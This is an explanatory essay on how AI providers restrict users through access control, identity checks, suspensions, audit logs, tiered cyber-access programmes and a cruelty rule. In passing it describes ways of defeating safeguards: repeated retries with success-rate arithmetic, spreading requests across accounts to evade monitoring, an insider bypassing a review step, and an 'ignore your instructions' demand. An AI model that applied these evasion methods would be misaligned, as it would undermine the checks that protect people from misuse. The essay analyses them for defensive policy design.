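# Restricting the people who use AI systems: access controls, dual authorisation, suspension and logging

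## Who can misuse an AI system, and where people can be stopped

Companies that run AI models guard against misuse by training the models to decline harmful requests and filtering what they write. They also restrict the people who use the models, by deciding who gets access and for what, requiring several people to approve a dangerous command, suspending accounts after repeated abuse, and recording attempts to get round the rules. Restrictions on people are far older than AI. Banks verify their customers' identities, and most leading DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such restrictions are still new in AI, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect that many options remain unexplored, in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

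Misuse means using an AI system to harm others or to break the rules that protect them. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their definition usefully separates misuse from accidents and from cases where the model goes wrong. But it leaves out misuse by the developer's own leaders, since a chief executive can hardly act against the developer's intent.

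### Providers, operators, users and insiders

Most people who use AI never hold a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model and offers access to it. The provider keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on machines it controls. There is often an operator in between, a business or public body that builds a service on the provider's model or directs how a system is used. The user is the person who sends requests through one of these services. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, uses nearly the same division, listing Anthropic (the provider), operators and users as the "principals" whose instructions the model should give weight to.

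Insiders do not appear on that list as a separate group. An insider is an employee, contractor or leader with privileged access to the system itself, and can work for a provider or an operator.

A user can do little more than send requests. An operator writes the standing instructions that accompany every request to the model, chooses which tools the model may use, and usually knows who its users are. The provider often does not know who they are, because it may see only a stream of requests from one business. But it can see activity across all its operators, control the filters, and cut off anyone's access. An insider can get into the systems behind the service and change the instructions for everybody, switch off a filter, delete a record or, at a provider, copy the model's weights.

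A user who tricks a chatbot normally changes one conversation, but an employee who can change the system may alter what it tells the public. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies on Musk's social media platform. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made a change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review step for such changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that this step "was circumvented". This account is xAI's own, and the example holds only if it is right.

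Losing weights is worse than losing instructions, because nobody can undo the copying. Shah and colleagues point out that building a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to its weights. They recommend giving access only to people who need it, for as long as they need it, and limiting how many people can access the weights on their own.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a biology assistant to universities. The company is an operator. It rents the model from a provider and adds its own instructions and ten thousand accounts. Four people connected with the company behave very differently.

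A student is writing coursework on viruses. Her questions are harmless but share many words with dangerous ones, so a filter sometimes blocks her by mistake. A persistent abuser wants help with something that would hurt people. The assistant refuses, and he returns day after day with a new version of the request. A safety tester also attacks the assistant's safeguards, but the operator pays her to do it and to report what she finds. Her individual requests look like the abuser's. A rogue administrator is an insider at the operator who manages the assistant's settings. He can rewrite its instructions and, unless something prevents him, tamper with its records. He cannot copy the weights, which the provider holds.

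### The path of one request

The student asks how an influenza virus enters a human cell. Her question passes through these steps:

1. She logs in. Access control acts here: the system enforces a rule on who may use which functions, sometimes after a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is.
2. The operator's software adds its instructions and forwards the question to the provider. It can attach a code that stands for the student. In OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for operators, the company calls this a safety identifier and recommends computing it from an email address or internal ID in scrambled form, so that no personal information travels with the request.
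3. An input classifier, a program that scores text for signs of misuse, checks the question. A high score can block it before the model receives it.
4. The model answers or refuses. If it can also act, for instance by changing files or placing orders, a proposed action can wait at this point for human approval. Dual authorisation means that at least two authorised people must approve.
5. An output classifier checks the question and the answer together and can block the answer.
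6. The system writes an entry in the audit log, a protected record of who did what, when, and how the system responded.
7. If flags have built up on the account, the provider or operator can suspend it, and the next login fails.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes almost this chain for a hypothetical developer. Both of the developer's classifiers immediately block and log harmful material. The developer temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. When the recorded incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

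OpenAI's published procedure is close to that design, except that the sanction may apply to the operator rather than the individual user. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models into risk levels. An operator whose traffic repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the operator loses access to the model. Safety identifiers are optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the company's most capable models for security work, says that OpenAI may cut off an entire organisation if it sends no identifiers, and only the affected user if it does. In the biology example, an operator that sent no identifiers could lose the assistant for all ten thousand accounts because of one abuser.

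No classifier checks the commands an administrator types into the settings console. Refusal training does not help either, because he is not asking the model for anything. The only safeguards that apply there are access control, dual authorisation and the audit log, and each works only if he cannot switch it off himself.

### Judging the request and judging the person

Denying a person access, slowing their answers, suspending their account and recording what they tried all apply to the person, so they carry over to that person's next request, whereas refusing a request or filtering an answer applies only to that piece of text.

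The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes a similar distinction in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, while access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has its own version. "Robustness" means that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model. "Usage monitoring" covers cases where refusals fail and the provider has to stop or catch those users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

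In practice, the two kinds of measure use some of the same systems. One classifier score can block a request and also count against the account. Delaying an answer falls between the two kinds. OpenAI may hold back an answer to a user it suspects while it runs extra checks, and release it if the checks pass.

A decision about a person can take into account context that the text alone doesn't provide. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell a safety tester from an abuser, because what distinguishes the tester is her agreement with the operator. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, since automated systems can detect a signal of concern but miss the intent behind it.

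### Why refusal is not enough

A person whose request is refused loses only a few seconds. If a harmful request gets past the safeguards with probability *p* on each try, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% after a hundred tries and 95% after three hundred, which take five hours at one try a minute.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates a person's chance of success if the model refuses the same request for the same reason every time, and understates it if the person learns from each refusal. There is some direct evidence that persistence alone can work. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task,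 and a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusal. That model had weak safeguards, and the best-defended models take far longer to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Still, AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

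Measures aimed at people make it harder to try again. Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as lost time. In their proposed evaluation, hired testers try to defeat the safeguards, and the developer adds hours to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team estimates how many hours to add by finding out how hard it is to get a new account past the identity checks. In the example above, the first success without bans takes a hundred tries on average, or an hour and forty minutes. If the provider bans an account after five refusals, the abuser will need about nineteen replacement accounts on average. That adds nineteen days if each account takes a day to get, but if each takes only a minute, it adds nineteen minutes and the ban achieves very little. OpenAI warns operators that blocking a user only works if the user cannot simply open another account.

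Better refusals would also not stop someone from pursuing a harmful project through requests that each look innocent, because no single request gives the model a reason to refuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines account-level monitoring, which means judging a user's requests together across sessions instead of one by one. Such monitoring needs a stable identity to link the requests, and a determined person could spread them over several accounts. As evidence that it can work in practice, the paper cites a campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, though Anthropic did not say how the activity was distributed among them.

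Refusing more requests does not solve the problem either, because stricter refusals affect students as well as abusers, and students are much less likely to keep trying. As Shah and colleagues remark, a model that refused everything would be harmless and useless. A provider can instead restrict who uses the system, giving vetted researchers what it withholds from everyone else.

Little is known about how much harder these measures make misuse in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

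### People who run the model themselves

These measures bind only people who depend on someone else's system. Some developers publish their model weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model and run it privately. That person is provider, operator, user and insider at once, so no one else can suspend their access, require a second approver or check the logs. The downloaded weights retain the model's refusal training, but AISI says this is often easy to undo. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The count does not measure how capable those models are.

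How much the gap matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time of its tests, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In a broader assessment, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about half a year earlier, in December 2025. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026. On these figures, restricting people only delays general access to a given capability by months, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

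Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before they publish it, which restricts the model rather than the people who use it. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect might not survive further training by people who download the models.

Restrictions on users can stop only people who depend on someone else to run the model, whether or not its weights are public. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can check, suspend and log them like any other provider. An insider who steals the weights of a closed model escapes every restriction on its users, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model does. The abuser in the biology example, once banned, can switch to a weaker model on his own computer. The administrator can do the same, but he cannot take the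 assistant's model with him as long as the provider guards its weights.

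## What counts as abuse: harming others, attacking safeguards, and cruelty to the AI

By "abusive users", a provider can mean people who seek help to harm others, people who try to defeat the model's safeguards, or people who are persistently cruel to the model. One person can do all three. The persistent abuser in the biology example does at least two, because he wants something dangerous and keeps rewording his request to get past the refusal. But each kind of conduct gives the provider a different reason to act, and that reason affects how much of the conduct justifies action and what would excuse it.

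To protect people outside the conversation, providers restrict users who seek help to harm others. A single request can be enough if the harm would be grave. Permission from whoever is at risk can sometimes excuse the conduct. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who sends input to the company's models, allows users to look for weaknesses in a computer system only with its owner's authorisation.

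An attack on safeguards can be dangerous even when the attacker asks for nothing harmful. A person who gets round a filter to make a chatbot swear has hurt nobody, but the same method may work for someone who wants help making a weapon. Because the safeguard belongs to the provider, bypassing it with the provider's permission is normally acceptable. Anthropic prohibits deliberate attempts to bypass its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

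A provider could restrict cruelty to the model even when it threatens no outsider or safeguard. It might do this for the sake of the model's welfare, if things can go better or worse for the model, or for people's sake, if being cruel to a machine makes someone crueller in general. It is much less clear who could permit such cruelty. If an AI can suffer, its provider's consent is not enough to justify cruelty to it, just as an owner's consent is not enough to justify tormenting a dog.

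### How Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) presents this mainly as exploratory work on AI welfare, with some relevance to alignment and safeguards.

Claude may end a chat when the user explicitly asks, or as a last resort when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exception can conflict with the feature's purpose. Anthropic found Claude averse to requests for information that would enable mass violence, but a person who keeps asking for it might be about to act on it, and Claude should then keep talking. Anthropic's only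 explanation for the exception is that it puts users' wellbeing first, but an open conversation at least leaves a chance of directing the person to help.

Once Claude has ended a chat, the user can't send new messages in it. They can continue their other conversations or start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended chat and carry on from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations. Ending a chat therefore restricts that conversation but not the user's access to Claude. This delays a determined abuser by a few seconds, about as long as a refusal does. Any benefit to the model would come from cutting short the longest exchanges.

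The feature also seems hard to trigger. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice it. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes its reporter's attempt to trigger it, during which Claude kept chatting. This was only one test, but the result fits the description of the feature as a last resort.

Anthropic based the feature on tests of Opus 4's stated preferences and behaviour before its release. Anthropic reports that the model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, showed a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it to. These behaviours arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after repeated refusals.

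The findings are evidence that the model behaves consistently. They are much weaker evidence about whether it feels anything, because developers train models to decline harmful requests, and that training could produce the same aversion in a model with no feelings. Anthropic's examples, sexual content involving minors and help with mass violence, are also requests to harm people, so they provide little evidence about how the model responds to insults.

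The feature has since spread beyond the chat apps. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists the model's main concerns in three long interviews. One was that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had no way to end a conversation. By October 2026 it had one, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026), which says the feature applies to both Claude.ai and Claude Code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) names the same two products. Neither article specifies which current models have the ability, and neither lists operators' own services, such as the biology assistant, among the products covered.

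### The October 2026 rule on cruelty

On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the company's first explicit rule against cruelty to its models. The rule, which took effect on 12 November, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The conduct has to be both sustained and needless, and the policy defines neither word. On a plain reading, the rule doesn't cover a single insult, because it isn't sustained, or weeks of abuse in a well-designed experiment, because it isn't needless.

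The exemptions appear in the announcement rather than in the clause itself, and *Can You Get Banned For Bullying AI?* (Pandey, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. Anthropic intends the rule for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It does not apply to common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research.

Anthropic writes other exceptions of this kind into the policy itself. The section on hacking permits authorised security research, and the rule against impersonating people permits clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The exemptions from the cruelty rule appear only in an announcement, so Anthropic could start enforcing the rule more strictly without changing the policy. The word "needless" in the rule gives users some protection, but Anthropic decides which cruelty is needless.

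Ending the chat remains the main response to cruelty, according to Tech Times UK. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the clause on cruelty doesn't explicitly mention bans. But the policy's general enforcement provision, which covers every rule, says Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic has therefore reserved the power to ban someone for cruelty. It has not published a threshold for doing so, and Tech Times UK reports that it has not confirmed whether it would ban repeat offenders.

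Claude can end conversations in only two products, but the policy also covers the end users of services that operators build on Claude. If the biology assistant ran on Claude, a student who tormented it for weeks would break Anthropic's rule, but Claude could not end the conversation. Any response would have to come from the operator or Anthropic, and it would probably affect her account.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's public stance on possible AI consciousness set it apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic, unlike other labs, already had an internal team working on model welfare.

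### The argument from the model's welfare

In 2025 Anthropic justified the chat-ending feature in a few lines. It was highly uncertain about Claude's moral status, and it was looking for low-cost measures in case welfare was possible. Extended to sanctions on cruel users, the argument needs four premises:

1. An AI model might have welfare.
2. If it does, sustained cruelty is bad for it.
3. A cheap precaution against a possible serious wrong is worth taking.
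4. Restricting cruel users is cheap.

Many people reject the first premise outright. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* objects in its headline that there is nobody to hurt. But the argument depends only on AI systems possibly having welfare. A critic would have to show that the chance of this is negligible, and no accepted test can do so. Supporters have no good way of estimating the chance either.

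One way to judge whether a model is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, is to ask it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that this model put its chance of being one at 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. After Opus 5 received internal documents, including a draft of Anthropic's own report on it, the estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. thezvi calls this stacking the deck, and suspects that models which give low numbers have been prevented from giving higher ones. A sceptic can answer that the numbers are too high because models learn from human writing, which is full of claims to be conscious. Either explanation can fit almost any number, so the estimates are poor evidence, and the first premise is reduced to the possibility that a model is a moral patient.

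The second premise gets less attention and is probably weaker. An insult hurts a person partly because she remembers it, cares what others think of her and fears what comes next. A model might have welfare without doing any of these things, and something quite different, such as a tedious task, might be bad for it instead. Supporters can reply that behaviour is the best guide available, and that Opus 4 tended to leave harmful conversations when it could, but that evidence is mostly about harmful requests.

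Research on rude prompts provides little evidence about whether a model feels anything when insulted. According to EconoTimes, a 2024 paper by Yin and colleagues found that impolite wording often lowered performance on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. Dobariya and Kumar found the opposite in 2025. On their fifty questions, ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite, a difference of two questions. Both studies measured the quality of answers, which can change after an insult even if the model felt nothing.

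A critic can object that the third premise would justify too many precautions. Almost anything might conceivably have welfare, including video game characters, and nobody proposes suspending the accounts of players who torture them. A supporter can answer that precautions should depend on how likely the wrong is, and that a system which expresses preferences and acts on them gives more reason for concern than a few lines of game code. I find this reply reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on how burdensome the precaution is.

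The fourth premise is true of some restrictions and false of others. Suppose Claude wrongly ends a novelist's chat and she loses a minute. Someone who uses the assistant for an hour a day would lose thirty hours, or 1,800 minutes, to a wrongful one-month suspension. If a genuine abuser would have started one cruel conversation a day, suspending them prevents thirty. At the same rate of mistakes, innocent users therefore lose sixty times as much time to suspensions as to ended chats for each cruel conversation stopped. Doubt about the model's welfare makes a much smaller difference, because moving from 15% to 41% raises the expected benefit less than threefold.

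These figures are invented, and they make the chat-ending feature look slightly better than it is, because Claude can end a conversation only after some of the cruelty has happened. Still, the gap is wide enough that the argument can justify ending chats without justifying suspensions. A provider that wanted to suspend people for cruelty would need better evidence for the first two premises, or a different argument.

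### The argument from effects on people

The alternative argument does not depend on whether AI has a mind. Immanuel Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. A chatbot answers in human language, so someone who is cruel to one might likewise get used to cruelty. Anthropic placed its new clause in a list that also prohibits bullying and harassing individuals, but it does not give this argument as its reason.

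Neither the policy nor the 2025 post offers evidence on whether cruelty to chatbots carries over to people. Shouting at a machine could even make someone calmer with colleagues afterwards. Researchers could study the question, which makes it more tractable than that of AI welfare. But evidence of a carry-over would not by itself justify restricting users. People also rehearse cruelty in novels and games, so a provider would have to explain why it should police this habit in particular.

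The argument that cruelty to AI coarsens people and the argument from model welfare give different answers in some cases. If a script sends insults to a model all night and nobody reads the replies, the insults can hardly coarsen anyone, but they would matter if the model had welfare. A crude talking toy has no plausible welfare, yet a child who screams at it every day may be learning something bad. Anthropic's rule protects "our models" whether or not anyone is watching, which fits the welfare argument better.

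### Hard cases

A novelist spends three weeks having the assistant play a prisoner while she plays the torturer. The cruelty has a purpose and she isn't seeking help to hurt anyone, so the announcement's exemption for dark creative themes should cover her. The case would be weaker if she never wrote the book. Anthropic's test is whether the purpose is discernible, and it may not be to a reviewer who sees only the transcript. Fiction is also not a general defence. The policy prohibits sexualising minors even in fiction or roleplay, and a story can be a cover for extracting dangerous information. A reviewer who suspects this should ask whether the information would work outside the story.

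A customer swears at a shop's chatbot for half an hour because it won't arrange a refund. The announcement exempts this because his frustration has an obvious purpose. He may also order the bot to ignore its instructions and fetch a human. A classifier could flag that as an attack on safeguards, though he only wants the service he paid for. If the chatbot is the shop's only channel for complaints, suspending him would also remove his way of getting the refund.

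The policy is least suited to a person in crisis. It prohibits soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm, so under a literal reading, a desperate person who asks for them has broken the rules. But providers usually restrict people who seek dangerous help in order to protect others, and here the user is the one in danger. Anthropic recognises this in the chat-ending feature, where it tells Claude to stay in the conversation. Its general provision on suspension has no matching exception, so a provider that follows both texts could still suspend the user's account.

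When people share an account, it is hard to tell who did what. Suppose four students share one login to the biology assistant, and each loses his temper with it once a week. None of them is persistently abusive, but account-level monitoring would show four outbursts a week, a pattern that no single student produced. A ban would create a further problem, because Anthropic prohibits giving a banned person access through somebody else's account. A student who was never at fault could break that rule by lending a laptop to a friend.

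### Safety researchers and the safe harbour

A safety researcher does what the rule against circumvention prohibits, often hundreds of times. The tester in the biology example has an agreement with the operator, but if the assistant ran on Claude, the policy would also require authorisation from Anthropic. Without it, Anthropic could suspend her for work that its own customer had ordered. An independent academic may have no agreement with either company.

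In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the terms and enforcement methods AI companies use to deter misuse also deter good-faith research, such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They also argued that companies' own research access programmes do not adequately make up for this, partly because the programmes are not independent of the companies' interests.

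They proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects such research from account suspension. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access to the system she is studying. To distinguish researchers from abusers, the company would let independent reviewers assess applications, so that it no longer chose who could examine its systems. Researchers who still lost their accounts could appeal.

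The obvious risk is that an abuser could pose as a researcher. Vetting reduces this risk because applicants have to give a name and describe their work. The protection also would not cover anyone who used the findings to hurt people. But vetting works best for people at universities and known institutes. A skilled amateur with no affiliation is harder to check, and may be just as likely to find a serious flaw.

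Anthropic has since adopted some measures that serve similar ends. Its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let eligible people apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Its account of its voluntary commitments also lists outside organisations that have tested its models, including AISI, CAISI and the independent evaluation group METR. In both arrangements Anthropic decides who gets access, which is what Longpre and colleagues wanted to change. Anthropic's exception for authorised security research covers people who use Claude to test systems with the owner's consent, but its policy offers no safe harbour to a researcher who attacks Claude's own safeguards in good faith without asking first.

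The announcement exempts model testing and research from the cruelty rule, and the passage that Pandey quotes doesn't require researchers to get permission first. A researcher can therefore insult Claude for weeks without asking anyone, but needs Anthropic's authorisation to try to get past its safeguards even once. This difference is defensible as long as the harm from a broken safeguard is much better established than any harm to the model.

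## Access controls: deciding who may use which capabilities

A provider's systems must be able to tell users apart before the provider can give them different permissions. Authentication checks that the person logging in is the one who opened the account, usually with a password or a security key. Identity verification establishes who that person is, usually from a passport or similar document. Authorisation determines what the account may do.

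The biology assistant authenticates the student whenever she logs in. The operator itself might never verify her identity, because her university did so when she enrolled. Her account authorises her to ask questions but not to edit the assistant's instructions.

Authentication, identity verification and authorisation can each fail while the others work. A thief who has a customer's password passes authentication, even though the operator's record of the customer's identity is accurate. A customer with a forged passport defeats identity verification, even if he guards his password carefully. With a rogue administrator, the operator knows who he is but has authorised him to do too much. OpenAI keeps the checks separate in its access programme for security specialists, where it can suspend a member's access because their login security has fallen below its standard, while the member remains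 identity-verified.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person no more access than their task needs, for no longer than the task takes. The student needs answers about published biology. For the two months her project lasts, a virologist at the same university might need help with experiments that the assistant normally declines to discuss. The administrator needs to edit settings but not to delete the record of his edits.

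Suppose forty of the assistant's ten thousand users are virologists, and each needs a restricted function for two months a year. If every account had the function all year, there would be 120,000 account-months in which somebody could misuse it. Under least privilege there would be 80. A thief who stole an account at random would find the function switched on about once in 1,500 thefts. But thieves choose their targets, and one who reads the university's staff pages will go for the virologists. Those forty accounts therefore still need strong protection, which is much cheaper to provide for them than for all ten thousand.

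Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes Claude's safeguards against hacking for approved security professionals. Anthropic advises approved organisations to reserve the most dangerous level of access for the few people whose work is still blocked at the level below, and to give most employees none. On its developer platform, an administrator must assign the access to a specific workspace other than the default one. OpenAI keeps its equivalent off, even for approved people, until an administrator enables it and the user turns it on for a request.

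All these settings cause trouble for honest users. OpenAI lists many reasons why an approved specialist might still get refusals, including the wrong workspace, the wrong project and a toggle left off. The virologist has a similar problem if her access expires before her experiment ends. When renewal is slow, people have a reason to request more access than they need or to borrow a colleague's account, and either habit undoes the benefit of restricting access.

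A provider also has to decide where to put the barrier, and Shah and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, everyone uses the same model, and a permission check applies only when a request involves a dangerous capability. Most people then never have to prove anything, but the barrier works only if the system detects dangerous requests. In the second, the public uses a version of the model without the capability, while approved users reach the full version through a separate, secured connection. Disguising a request doesn't help there, because the public model lacks the capability. But such a model is hard to make. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues considered the methods for removing a single capability immature and likely to damage legitimate uses. AISI's later result on filtering the training data of protein models suggests that removal can work in at least one field.

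### A know-your-customer check, step by step

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. Shah and colleagues write that the US Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, and that banks examine customers with ties to high-risk countries more closely. US guidance for companies that sell synthetic genes recommends also checking that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

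An early proposal to bring such checks to AI targeted people who build models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify any customer using enough of it to train a frontier model. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced AI hardware, so a Chinese firm that could not legally buy the chips could rent time on them. Egan and Heim pointed out that renting allows more control than selling, because a cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut it off at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. Similarly, a developer has more control over access to a model it hosts than over a copy of the weights that someone else holds.

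Their scheme would have spared small customers by setting a threshold of total computation, and it left the use of finished models aside. Providers have since built checks for that purpose themselves. If one of the virologists asks for the restricted function, a full check has four steps:

1. She provides evidence of identity. Under the process in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she would hold an original government photo ID up to a camera and perhaps take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. This step shows that a real person with that name is applying, and makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban.
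2. She states her purpose. Shah and colleagues suggest a written statement of intended use, modelled on the review that many universities require before research that could also serve a weapon. The statement has to be specific enough for later conduct to contradict it. "Virus research" would permit almost anything, whereas "comparing how three influenza strains bind to cells, March and April" would not.
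3. The provider grants a tier, meaning a set of permissions, which may be lower than the one she asked for. At this stage Anthropic wants evidence of competence as well as good intentions. An in-house team that attacks its own company's systems to test them must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance, and must show certifications, published work or a past test report.
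4. The provider compares her use with her purpose. Shah and colleagues borrow warning signs from finance, such as a volume of activity well above what the customer led the bank to expect, a change in who owns the account, or connections from high-risk countries. If the virologist's account starts asking about a different pathogen at fifty times the usual rate, she may have changed her plans or someone else may be using it. Either way the provider has a reason to ask.

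Someone who plans to misuse a system can pass the first three steps if they are patient and have a clean record and a plausible job. Only comparing their use with their stated purpose can catch them, and only after they have had some access. This comparison also requires records, so Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data.

Because US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums across several days or banks to avoid being reported. Lawmakers then made this splitting a crime. Shah and colleagues recommend that AI developers likewise penalise users who try to evade monitoring, for example by letting an unauthorised person use an approved account.

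### How a provider sees an operator's users

The assistant's ten thousand users all reach the provider through the operator's single account, so the provider can't tell them apart unless the operator labels its requests, for instance with the safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends. An identifier can be a hash of the user's email address. The same address always produces the same hash, so the provider can count flags against the student without learning her name.

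Suppose an operator has 10,000 student users who each send five requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. The operator's account then gets fifty false flags a day. If an abuser adds forty more, the provider sees a total of ninety, which it might attribute to heavier use during exams. If each request carries a user identifier, the provider can see that the abuser gets forty flags a day while the average student gets one every two hundred days. It can then block the abuser without affecting the other 9,999 users.

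The provider has to trust the operator to label people correctly. If an operator gives one person several codes, through carelessness or to keep a good customer, it hides the pattern in that person's use. A user who registers with two email addresses hides it too.

Scrambling the address also gives less privacy than it seems to, because anyone who already has a list of addresses can scramble each one in the same way and look for a match. An operator can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the calculation. But if every operator uses its own secret, the same abuser will have unrelated codes at different operators, so the provider can't connect the codes and loses some of its ability to follow the abuser from one service to the next.

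For the most dangerous capabilities, providers mostly avoid the problem by limiting what operators may pass on. OpenAI does not let members of its standard programme extend their access to customers. With separate approval, Anthropic allows a managed service in which the operator's staff run the model and give customers only finished work they have reviewed. It also considers applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. If Anthropic applied the same rules to biology, an assistant that students question directly could not offer them the restricted function.

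### Tiered access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public but offered it to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike among the first partners. Nearly fifty organisations took part at the start, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

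Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company said it would block Fable 5's responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer in most of those cases. Ordinary users could therefore use the stronger model for most purposes, and the student with coursework on viruses could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, if a classifier wrongly flagged her question.

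OpenAI started its programme for security specialists in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the later addition of tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The programme now has the name Daybreak. In October Anthropic divided its own single level of access into three. By early December the two companies offered these tiers:

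| Tier | Who may apply | What members gain | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Fewer blocks on incident response, malware analysis and checking for flaws | Individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Help with authorised break-in tests and with writing exploits | 75 users |
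| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | Help with the highest-severity techniques | 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Normally standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

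The benefits of membership depend on the model and the subject as well as the tier. OpenAI gives individuals with Daybreak Blue fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic adjusts only its safeguards on hacking, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. It also prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and election interference.

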